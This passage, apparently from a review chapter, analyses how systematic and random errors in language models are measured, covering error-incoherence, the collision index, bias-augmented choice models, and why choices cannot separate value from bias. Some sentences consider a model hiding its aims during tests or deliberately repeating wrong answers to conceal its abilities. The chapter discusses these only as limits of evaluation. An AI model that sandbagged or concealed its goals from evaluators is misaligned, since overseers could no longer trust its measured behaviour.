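### Reasoning length and error-incoherence

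Hägele and colleagues wanted to know whether advanced AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They measured error-incoherence, the share of a model's total error that is variance:

error-incoherence = Σᵢ variance(qᵢ) / Σᵢ [bias(qᵢ) + variance(qᵢ)]

The sums run over all questions qᵢ, and the bias is squared as in the earlier formula. A value of 0 means every error repeats exactly. Because the sums come before the division, questions with more error count for more.

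The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family up to 32 billion parameters, with at least 30 samples per question. The multiple-choice tests were GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 5,700 questions from MMLU. Each model answered each of these questions three times with each of ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt.

On SWE-bench, where a model repairs faults in real software, each of 500 tasks was run 30 times. Each run produced a list of ones and zeros recording which unit tests the repaired program passed, and this list was compared with a list of all ones.

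Their main results for multiple-choice questions replace the squared distance with a logarithmic one. If f is the probability distribution over the options in one sample and c is the correct option,

error = E[−log f(c)]

bias = −log f̄(c), where f̄(a) ∝ exp(E[log f(a)])

and the variance is whatever remains. The average f̄ multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. Sonnet 4 and the OpenAI models stated a probability for each option. If a sample names only one option, the formula would need the logarithm of zero for the others, so Hägele and colleagues replace the zeros with about 10⁻¹². They report the same general pattern with the squared formula, although the two can give quite different values for a single question.

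To study the effect of reasoning length, they divided the questions into equal groups by how many tokens a model used on them. Error-incoherence rose with length for every model and in every kind of test. Its level and rate of increase were nearly the same for Qwen3 models of all sizes, even though the larger ones were more accurate. On SWE-bench, where length meant the number of actions, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose most steeply, while o4-mini's started higher and rose less.

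Models also reason longer on harder questions, so this comparison cannot separate length from difficulty. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the samples for each question at the median length and compared the two halves. Accuracy was about the same in both, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. SWE-bench runs with more actions than usual showed the same pattern.

The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long Qwen3-32B reasoned about them and compared model sizes within each group. Bias fell with size at about the same rate in every group, but variance fell quickly on the easy questions and slowly on the hardest. Larger models were therefore less error-incoherent on easy questions and somewhat more error-incoherent on the hardest, although Hägele and colleagues describe the second trend as noisy.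 Gemma 3 models showed the same rise on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 models did not.

The result for easy questions agrees with Tan and colleagues' result if SciQ and TriviaQA count as easy. Both datasets mostly ask for short facts that need little reasoning, and on both the systematic share of error rose as models grew.

When Hägele and colleagues raised the providers' reasoning-budget setting, error-incoherence on GPQA fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. It differed much more between shorter and longer samples of the same question when the length varied by chance.

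In one experiment, 320 samples were drawn from o4-mini for each GPQA question, and the stated probabilities were averaged in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, the variance fell in proportion to 1/E, where E is the number of samples in a group, and the squared bias stayed constant. At that rate, averaging eight answers would reduce an error-incoherence of 0.5 to 0.11.

In one experiment that used greedy decoding, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that steps toward the lowest point of a four-dimensional, bowl-shaped function. They started each network from 4,096 positions and measured where it ended up. As network size increased, the networks ended closer to the target, and their bias shrank faster than their variance, so error-incoherence rose.

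A greedy network takes the same path every time it starts from the same position, so the variance here is across starting positions. An evaluator who repeated one start would find only bias. In the experiment, the larger networks' errors were less consistent in direction from one start to another, which is compatible with every error being repeatable.

### Objections to the Hot Mess paper

The paper appeared in early 2026 and soon drew criticism, much of it about terminology. The first version called the measure "incoherence", which suggests muddled thinking or a lack of stable goals. A model with a squared bias of one in a million and a variance of one in a thousand has an error-incoherence of 0.999, even though it rarely errs. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to every question scores zero. Critics also pointed out that the best strategy in some games is to choose at random,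 so a perfect player could look incoherent.

The researchers accepted part of this criticism. They adopted the narrower term "error-incoherence" and explained that it describes the makeup of the errors, not their number. They also conceded that they had written the accompanying blog post hastily.

Critics also thought the paper overstated the effect of size, because error-incoherence stayed level or fell with size in most of the experiments. One of the researchers replied that two of the three kinds of evidence, the small networks and a survey, showed a clear rise, and only the tests of language models were mixed. But the language model tests bear most directly on the question. The variance in the network experiment comes from the starting positions. In the survey, five people ranked 60 animals, people, institutions and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning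 roughly how well a single fixed goal explains their behaviour. Coherence in this sense is different from how much of an error is due to variance. In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent, which fits the evidence better.

A third dispute concerns difficulty. Harder tasks do not necessarily raise error-incoherence, though some readers found the effect of length obvious, reasoning that harder tasks cause more slips and that slips are variance. On a two-option question, error-incoherence equals accuracy, so it falls as the question gets harder. Across many questions, it depends on how the failures are distributed. If a model always gets 95 easy questions right and always gets 5 wrong, its error-incoherence is 0. If it gets each of 100 harder two-option questions right 60% of the time, its error-incoherence is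 0.6. Harder questions may raise the measure because the model answers them inconsistently.

Splitting the samples at the median length avoids this problem, because both halves contain the same questions. One critic suggested that the remaining difference could instead arise because a short argument may be able to support only one or two of a question's options, while a long argument could support any of them. The scatter in long samples would then reflect the question, and any solver might show it. The experiment does not rule this out, and Hägele and colleagues do not claim to have found the mechanism.

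Hägele and colleagues equate failures dominated by bias with "consistent pursuit of the wrong objective". Critics answered that bias also arises when a model pursues the right objective but lacks the ability to reach it. Of the objections to the paper, this one matters most for repeatable errors. The smallest networks, for example, missed the lowest point of the bowl because they were weak imitators, not because they were pursuing a different objective.

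One of the researchers replied that a lack of ability can produce a tendency to behave in a certain way, and that a model secretly pursuing its own goal would produce mostly bias. Both points are reasonable, but an evaluator still can't infer an aim from a bias. A model that mistakenly counts two r's in "strawberry" every time has an error-incoherence of 0, and so would a model that knew the right count but deliberately answered two every time. Critics also noted that a model that hid its aims during tests would make only ordinary mistakes there, so evaluators could measure mostly variance in its errors.

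The paper divides bias into the gap between the model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. Errors from inability and errors from pursuing a different aim both fall in the first gap, so this division doesn't separate them.

### Switching reasoning on with the weights fixed

Althoubi compared Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning mode on and off, using the same weights for each model in both modes. He measured the collision index, the probability that two wrong answers to the same question are identical. He included only questions that a model got wrong at least twice in eight samples. Only 25 of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500 qualified for Qwen3-8B with reasoning on.

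The last two columns of the table show how many questions each model got mostly wrong, meaning fewer than half of its usable samples were right. The first three tests contain mathematics problems with open answers. GPQA-Diamond has four options per question and MMLU-Pro has ten.

| Test | Model | Collision index, reasoning on | Collision index, off | Mostly wrong, on | Mostly wrong, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
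| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.509 | 0.379 | 3.4% | 11.4% |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.487 | 0.297 | 3.0% | 11.8% |
| AIME | 8B | 0.263 | 0.141 | 17.0% | 79.8% |
| AIME | 32B | 0.193 | 0.096 | 13.9% | 78.7% |
| AMC | 8B | 0.253 | 0.218 | 6.0% | 30.5% |
| AMC | 32B | 0.594 | 0.163 | 4.8% | 31.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 8B | 0.771 | 0.650 | 33.9% | 47.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 32B | 0.744 | 0.609 | 27.3% | 38.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.748 | 0.601 | 15.0% | 21.4% |
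| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.771 | 0.590 | 11.4% | 18.6% |

Reasoning raised the collision index in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the probability of ten increases would be 1 in 1,024, but the comparisons involve only two models and are not fully independent. The 95% interval for the difference excludes zero in six of the ten comparisons.

With reasoning on, the models made fewer errors, so the two averages cover different questions. Althoubi repeated the comparison using only questions on which both modes made at least two errors. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions, with a median increase of 0.124, compared with 0.133 in the original comparison. Only three of the nine intervals exclude zero in his table, though he reports four in the text.

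He also reports that reasoning reduced the number of distinct answers on the mathematics tests to between 43% and 65% of the number without it. This is weaker evidence of concentration, because a more accurate model produces fewer wrong answers. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B was wrong in about 4% of its samples with reasoning and 16% without it.

A fixed preference for certain letters could also make wrong answers match on the multiple-choice tests. Althoubi argues that such a preference cannot explain the difference between the two modes, because both use the same weights and prompt. But the written reasoning changes the text before the final answer, so the preference could differ between modes. Shuffling the options in each mode, as Ding did with other models, would test whether it does.

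The non-reasoning mode also wrote text before answering, averaging 1,405 tokens per question, compared with 6,324 for the reasoning mode. The experiment therefore compares two trained ways of working on a problem, one much longer than the other.

Voting should help less when errors are more concentrated, but reasoning also leaves fewer errors to correct. The share of questions that models answered wrong most of the time fell in all ten comparisons, from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%. On MATH-500, across all eight model configurations in the study, voting among eight samples raised accuracy by 1.1 points with reasoning and 3.5 points without. But the reasoning models had less room to improve, and voting recovered about a quarter of the available points in both groups.

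Agreement between samples predicted correctness slightly less well with reasoning on. For Qwen3-8B, turning reasoning on lowered the AUROC of agreement from 0.952 to 0.918 on MATH-500 and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other tests together. Althoubi also tried giving confident answers more weight in the vote, but none of the 280 combinations of weighting method, model and test significantly beat an ordinary vote after correction for the number of comparisons.

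The index did not change consistently with model size. Althoubi reports it on MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro for two sizes each of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The larger Qwen3 model had a lower index in five of six comparisons across the two modes. The larger Gemma and Olmo models had a higher index in all six of their comparisons.

### How both results can hold

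Hägele and colleagues found that errors vary more when models reason longer, while Althoubi found that wrong answers coincide more when reasoning is on. Both tested Qwen3 on GPQA questions, so different models or subjects cannot fully explain the contrast.

Error-incoherence includes the variation between right and wrong answers, while the collision index compares only wrong answers. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Its error-incoherence under the squared formula is 0.5, because bias and variance are both 0.5. Its collision index is 1, because any two of its wrong answers match.

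An exact formula connects the measures on a single question. Let q be the probability of a right answer and C the probability that two wrong answers coincide. The squared bias is (1 − q)² for the missing probability on the right answer plus (1 − q)²C for the probability on the wrong ones. The total error is 2(1 − q). Dividing the first by the second gives the systematic share, so

error-incoherence = 1 − (1 − q)(1 + C) / 2

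Error-incoherence therefore rises with accuracy and falls as wrong answers match more often. The table shows both versions of the measure for a four-option question, assuming each sample gives a single option.

| Answers when resampled | Error-incoherence, squared | Error-incoherence, logarithmic | Collision index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half right, otherwise one fixed wrong option | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
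| Half right, otherwise three wrong options equally often | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Never right, one fixed wrong option | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Never right, three wrong options equally often | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.33 |

In the logarithmic version, the error on the question in the first row is almost all variance, even though the model gives the same wrong answer whenever it errs. This is because a small number replaces zero probabilities. When a sample names the wrong option, the right one gets a probability of about 10⁻¹², which adds 27.6 to the error, while the bias is only log 2, or 0.69.

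Reasoning can raise both error-incoherence and the probability that two wrong answers coincide. Suppose a model without reasoning is right 20% of the time and its wrong answers coincide with probability 0.4. Its error-incoherence, by the squared formula, is 0.44. With reasoning, it is right 50% of the time and its wrong answers coincide with probability 0.6. Error-incoherence rises to 0.60 because the model now switches between right and wrong answers more often.

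This explanation does not cover the comparison of shorter and longer samples, where average accuracy hardly changed. If accuracy stayed the same on every question, error-incoherence under the squared formula could rise only if the wrong answers matched each other less often. Accuracy could also have risen on some questions and fallen on others, leaving the average unchanged.

If unusually long attempts do scatter the wrong answers, that is compatible with Althoubi's result. Switching on the reasoning mode may help a model settle on one answer, right or wrong, while a model that runs much longer than usual may have failed to settle. This fits an experiment Althoubi cites, in which forcing a reasoning model to continue past its natural stopping point spread out its answers and lowered its accuracy.

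His released data include the answer and length of each of the 74,944 samples, so other researchers could compare the collision index in shorter and longer samples from the same model. With eight samples per question, splitting them in half by length would leave only four in each group, and many questions would have too few errors to use.

### How far the evidence reaches

None of these studies covers the largest commercial models of 2026. Tan and colleagues used Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral models. Hägele and colleagues note that their models were at the frontier in the summer of 2025, when they did the research. Althoubi tested only open models of up to 32 billion parameters.

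Newer models still make repeatable errors, as the car-wash question and the finance study of GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed. Those tests did not compare several sizes of one model or vary how much it reasoned, so they do not show whether repeatable errors are becoming a larger or smaller share of all errors.

The same tests will also become less informative as models improve. Qwen3-32B with reasoning on made two or more errors on only 26 of the 500 problems in MATH-500, and a stronger model would do so on even fewer. Mistakes in the answer key would then account for a larger share of the apparent errors.

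## Choice models that include bias, and what choices cannot identify

Knowing how much of a model's error is systematic does not tell an evaluator which wrong answer to expect. A choice model can predict that answer only if it has a term for the bias. The simplest way to extend the Boltzmann formula is to add one to the value of each option, along with a small chance of a blind slip:

P(a | x) = (1 − ε) · exp(β[U(a) + b(a, x)]) / Σ_c exp(β[U(c) + b(c, x)]) + ε / n

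The bias b(a, x) makes option a more or less attractive on questions with features x, such as how the tokenizer splits a word. It stays the same on every resample. The lapse rate ε is the probability that the chooser picks one of the n options at random, regardless of value or bias.

Suppose the right answer is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and a bias adds 2 to the value of the wrong one. At β = 3, with no lapses, the model is wrong 95% of the time. The ordinary formula cannot produce this error rate at any β ≥ 0. If β is infinite, the model gives the same wrong answer on every run, as it does under greedy decoding.

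Lapses work like the economists' trembles. Adding them would correct the earlier estimate from 99 routine successes and one costly error, because an infinite β with a lapse rate of 2% predicts 99% accuracy instead of 90%. But lapses occur independently on each run, so explaining why the costly error recurs in ten runs out of ten requires a bias rather than a lapse rate.

### Bias terms for tokens and question direction

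For letter counting, let m(t) be the number of r's that a model has stored for token t. If x is a word made of the tokens t₁ to t_k, the bias could be

b(a, x) = κ if a = m(t₁) + … + m(t_k), and 0 otherwise

where κ is the strength of the bias. With the wrong count for *berry* described earlier, the term favours "2" for "strawberry", and if κ is greater than 1, "2" becomes the most likely answer. When every letter has its own token, the stored counts are presumably correct, so the same term favours "3". It also predicts mistakes on other words. If "cranberry" and "blueberry" end in the same token, the model should count two r's and one r instead of three and two. A model that habitually answers "1" needs a different term, with b = κ for the answer "1" whatever the word, and splitting the word differently should not help it.

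For the reversal curse, let d(x) be 1 if the question runs against the order of the training text and 0 if it follows that order:

b(a, x) = −κ · d(x) if a is the right name, and 0 otherwise

At κ = 1, the bias cancels the value of the right name, so it has the same value as the wrong ones. This roughly matches what Berglund and colleagues found in GPT-3's probabilities. The β fitted earlier to the trained order can now be used in both directions, because the choice model predicts chance accuracy in the reverse order. GPT-3 scored even lower than expected from guessing among the thirty names, but it could also give answers outside that list.

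The token bias favours one wrong answer, so it produces a self-consistent error. The direction bias removes the right answer's advantage without favouring any wrong one, so the answers scatter.

### The Preference-Behavior Model

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, fitted a much fuller model of this kind to language models' choices in three games. In each game, a language model plays one to five rounds with a scripted partner whose rule is given in the prompt, and both players choose a number from 0 to 10 each round. In the first game, a player who contributes loses something, but in most scenarios the partner gains more than the giver loses. In the second, the players risk losing tokens if they contribute too little together. In the third, they draw on a shared stock that can collapse. The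 choices also affect an environmental score, which does not change anyone's earnings.

The Preference-Behavior Model estimates how much weight the language model gives to its own earnings, its partner's earnings, the gap between the two, and the environment. At the same time, it estimates five ways the language model's choices can depart from those priorities.

| Mechanism | Parameter | What it describes |
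|---|---|---|
| Precision | β | How closely choices follow the calculated values |
| Discounting | δ | How much later rounds count |
| Short planning | ω | How often the model considers only the current round |
| Repetition bias | r | A pull toward the previous action, or away from it |
| Lapses | ε | How often the model picks at random |

The formula for a choice combines them:

P(a) = (1 − ε) · [(1 − ω) · p_full(a) + ω · p_one(a)] + ε / 11

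Both p_full and p_one are proportional to exp(βQ(a) + r · R(a)), where Q(a) is the value of action a, and R(a) is 1 if a was the previous action and 0 otherwise. To calculate Q(a), p_full uses all remaining rounds, with discounting, and p_one uses one round. In the notation above, the repetition bias is b(a, x) = r/β for the previous action. Discounting and short planning are also biases, but they change Q(a) instead of adding a separate term.

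Abels and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B at temperature 0.6. They instructed each model to adopt 24 different sets of priorities in turn, and also ran it without these instructions. For each game, they randomly chose 100 of the 500 scenarios and ran each one ten times to see how much the choices varied under identical conditions. These repetitions help estimate β and ε.

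The fit treats all these choices as independent, so a mistake that recurs in all ten runs can make the estimates look more precise than they are, as in the earlier example with 100 questions. The prediction tests avoid part of this problem because Abels and colleagues always kept a scenario's repetitions together when they held out data.

On held-out scenarios, the joint model predicted choices better than an optimal planner with the instructed priorities. It also beat a version that kept the instructed priorities but fitted all five mechanisms, on all six measures of prediction in every game. Fitting the priorities while assuming nearly perfect choice gave worse predictions than the joint model on most measures. These results support estimating values and imperfections together. They do not show how much the other four mechanisms add to β, because the published comparisons do not include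 an ordinary Boltzmann model with both the priorities and β fitted.

The researchers then used the parameters from one game to predict choices in another without refitting them. These parameters usually predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as an optimal planner that knew the instructions. The exceptions were Qwen's choices in the shared-stock game and Muse's contributions in the first game when predicted from its behaviour in the third. For all three models, parameters from the game with the risk of loss best predicted choices in the other two. The transferred parameters also gave the observed choices much higher probabilities than the planner did, but this is a less demanding test because the planner assigns almost all its probability to a single action.

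The precision parameter, β, still mixes two kinds of error. Abels and colleagues explain that a language model may depart from the calculated values because it evaluates the actions badly or because its selection among them varies. The formula has no term for misjudging a particular scenario the same way every time. If that happens, the fit has to lower β, raise the lapse rate, or change another parameter, possibly one of the priorities.

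For example, when models were told to care only about the environment, their estimated weight on it averaged 0.985 in the game with the risk of loss and 0.879 in the contribution game, but only 0.423 in the shared-stock game. The models may have followed the instruction less closely in that game or misjudged which actions would protect the stock. The utility formula may also suit that game less well. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that fitting preferences and decision-making together does not uniquely separate them.

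### Varying β with the likely bias

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes a simpler change for training on people's comparisons between pairs of responses. It keeps the Boltzmann formula but gives each comparison its own β. A language model acting as a judge estimates the probability D that the preferred response reflects a cognitive bias, and then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D)))

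On the larger of two data sets, the threshold t was 0.4 and the steepness k was 30. With these values, a comparison with D = 0.3 has a β of 0.95 and counts almost fully, while one with D = 0.5 has a β of 0.05 and hardly counts.

The experiment simulated biased people by marking the biased response as preferred in three out of four comparisons. After training with a variable β, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters gave the correct response 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the untrained model and about 1.7% for models trained on the same data with a fixed β. No fixed β can help here, because most of the comparisons favor the biased response.

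The gain depended on how accurately the judge identified the type of bias. For the 21 types it identified with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct responses rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four types it identified with less than 55% accuracy, the share rose by at most one point.

This method can ignore a biased comparison but cannot reverse it, because even β = 0 only treats the choice as random. If all the comparisons on a subject are biased, the learner has nothing left to learn from. With a bias term of known direction and size, the learner could still infer the preference behind those comparisons.

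The same limit would matter if an evaluator applied the method to a language model's own answers, although it was not designed for that. Lowering β on the "strawberry" question predicts that the model will guess between "2" and "3", so it cannot explain a model that answers "2" nearly every time.

The method also needs some correct answers in advance, because they provide information that choices alone could not. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias type to find the types on which the judge had the direction backwards, and reversed its scores for those. They also used labelled data to choose k and t.

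### Why choices alone cannot separate value from bias

The argument that choices cannot separate value from bias has three premises.

1. The evaluator observes only choices. They may have as many as they like, and may even know the exact probability of every answer to every question.
2. Value and bias affect the choices only through their sum, U + b.
3. Nothing restricts b, which may take any value for any option on any question.

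Now take any other utility U′ and set

b′ = U + b − U′

Then U′ + b′ = U + b, so the two accounts give the same probability to every answer at every β and every lapse rate, and therefore fit the data equally well.

In the earlier invented "strawberry" example, the log-odds of "2" over "3" are ln(0.93/0.06), or 2.74. If β is 1 and there are no lapses, the bias toward "2" must exceed the extra value of "3" by 2.74. Many pairs of numbers satisfy this:

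| Account of the model | Value of "3" over "2" | Bias toward "2" |
|---|---|---|
| Aims at the right answer but has a strong bias | 1 | 3.74 |
| Does not care which answer it gives | 0 | 2.74 |
| Prefers "2" and has no bias | −2.74 | 0 |
| Strongly prefers "2" but has a bias toward "3" | −10 | −7.26 |

More samples would make the estimate of 2.74 more precise, but they would not be evidence for any row over the others. New questions do not help either, because b may be different for them. A model could also repeat a wrong answer deliberately, for instance to hide what it can do, and its choices would fit that explanation equally well.

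Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more general result that does not assume that value and bias are additive. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. Even if an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward function is compatible with that behaviour given some planner, since a planner can ignore the reward and simply produce the behaviour. Although the paper is about people, the proof covers any deterministic behaviour, including greedy decoding.

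An obvious response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and they show that this measure does not rule out three absurd explanations:

- The person values nothing and acts by a fixed rule.
- The person values exactly what they do in each situation and chooses perfectly.
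- The person values the opposite of everything they do and always picks the worst option.

Each absurd account needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code. A sensible account must also contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter. If one wrong letter count for *berry* explains a model's mistakes on a dozen words, the sensible account is compact, but so is the description of the behaviour, and the absurd accounts can be built from that description.

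Preferring simpler explanations also fails to distinguish a sensible account from its opposite. If a planner p and a reward R explain the behaviour, so do the reward −R and a planner that reverses the sign of any reward before applying p. The reversal adds almost nothing to the length of the program.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible accounts are more complex than the absurd ones, because they must specify the strength of every bias. They support this with qualitative arguments. All of their results on simplicity assume a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest program.

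In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without a proof. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any series of observations. The observer must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants, a problem he considers wide open. Better prediction does not solve it, because a perfect prediction includes the person's mistakes. To improve on the person's behaviour, the observer has to know which parts are mistakes, so the error model "isn't an afterthought", in Christiano's words. An evaluator who can predict all of a language model's answers also needs an independent way to tell which ones are errors.

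### What restrictions can identify

The argument fails if the third premise is false, and in practice evaluators do restrict b. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about one another's preferences and irrational behaviour. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that do not come from observation. Christiano concedes that a simple error model can be good enough in a narrow domain where people behave nearly rationally.

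A test with an answer key is a narrow domain of this kind. If the evaluator sets the value of the right answer to 1 and of the wrong one to 0, and B is the bias toward the wrong answer, then

ln[P(wrong) / P(right)] = β(B − 1)

This still leaves two unknowns, because a large β with a small bias gives the same log-odds as a small β with a large bias. The evaluator can estimate β from questions they assume are free of the bias. Suppose the model gets 88% of two-option counting questions right when every letter has its own token. Then β = 2, and the 2.74 from "strawberry" gives B = 1 + 2.74/2, or 2.37. The calculation assumes that β is the same for both kinds of question.

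An answer key defines only what the evaluator counts as right, so B measures how far the model departs from the key, whatever the reason.

An evaluator without an answer key can estimate value and bias separately by assuming that they depend on different things. Suppose a model chooses option A 90% of the time when A comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. The log-odds of choosing A are 2.20 and −0.41. If value depends only on an option's content and bias only on its position, then the average of the two log-odds, 0.90, is the effect of value, and half their difference, 1.30, is the effect of position. Without the position bias, the model would choose A about 71% of the time.

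The assumption that the model places no value on choosing the first option is not proven by the data, but most evaluators would accept it because that would be an odd thing to value. Changing the token boundaries without changing the text relies on a similar assumption. If the miscount disappears, someone could still maintain that the model prefers "2" whenever the tokenizer splits the word in the usual way, but they would have to accept that the model has a preference about tokenization.

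Held-out questions test whether a restricted bias term can predict new answers. A term with a separate value for every question fits all past answers but predicts nothing about a new one. The term based on stored letter counts has far fewer free values and could easily fail on "cranberry". But success on held-out questions supports only the sum of value and bias. Any U′ with its matching b′ would have predicted the same answers, so the split still depends on the restrictions. The same limit applies to the held-out results for the Preference-Behavior Model.

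### A precedent in children's arithmetic

Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977) at Bolt Beranek and Newman applied similar restrictions to schoolchildren's mistakes. In *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, they observed that teachers often blamed wrong answers on erratic behaviour. In the researchers' experience, pupils were good at following procedures but often followed the wrong ones. The researchers called such a faulty procedure a bug.

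One pupil added 328 and 917 and got 1345 instead of 1245. He correctly carried a 1 from the ones column to the tens, but then added the same 1 again in the hundreds. A child who counts carries on his fingers could do this by forgetting to fold them back. The report gives several of his sums and two new problems, so readers can check their diagnosis by predicting his answers to the new ones.

Another pupil's teacher thought for much of the school year that his answers were random, and at first Brown and colleagues thought so too. Whenever a column came to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and forgot the other one. For 2975 + 1828, he worked from the right:

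- 5 + 8 = 13, so he wrote 1.
- 7 + 2 = 9, so he wrote 9.
- 9 + 8 = 17, so he wrote 1.
- 2 + 1 = 3, so he wrote 3.

The student answered 3191 to an addition word problem whose correct answer is 4803. He had understood the problem, but the teacher saw only the final number and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too. The same bug appeared in his multiplication.

Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, presented a system for finding such bugs automatically, meant to explain why a pupil makes a mistake and not just record it. According to Brown and VanLehn, this system and its successor analysed the work of thousands of pupils and produced an extensive catalogue of subtraction bugs. Each diagnosis is a combination of bugs from a fixed list.

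A bug can be written directly as a bias b. If g(x) is the answer that the faulty procedure gives to sum x, then b(a, x) = κ when a = g(x) and 0 otherwise, and lapses account for ordinary slips. The answer key fixes the values, the catalogue restricts the bias, and new sums test the diagnosis. Sums suit this method because they have so many possible wrong answers that correctly predicting one, such as 3191, is strong evidence for the bug. On a two-option question, anyone who expects an error can predict the wrong answer, so a correct prediction is weak evidence about the error's cause.

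Orey and Burton (1992; a different Burton) report in *The Trouble With Error Patterns* that programs for diagnosing subtraction errors had been unable to diagnose about half the children they analysed. Some of those children may have been making random slips, and others may have had bugs missing from the catalogue. Asking a child the same sums again would help tell these cases apart, just as resampling does for a language model. A wrong answer that recurs but matches nothing in the catalogue probably comes from a bug nobody has described yet.
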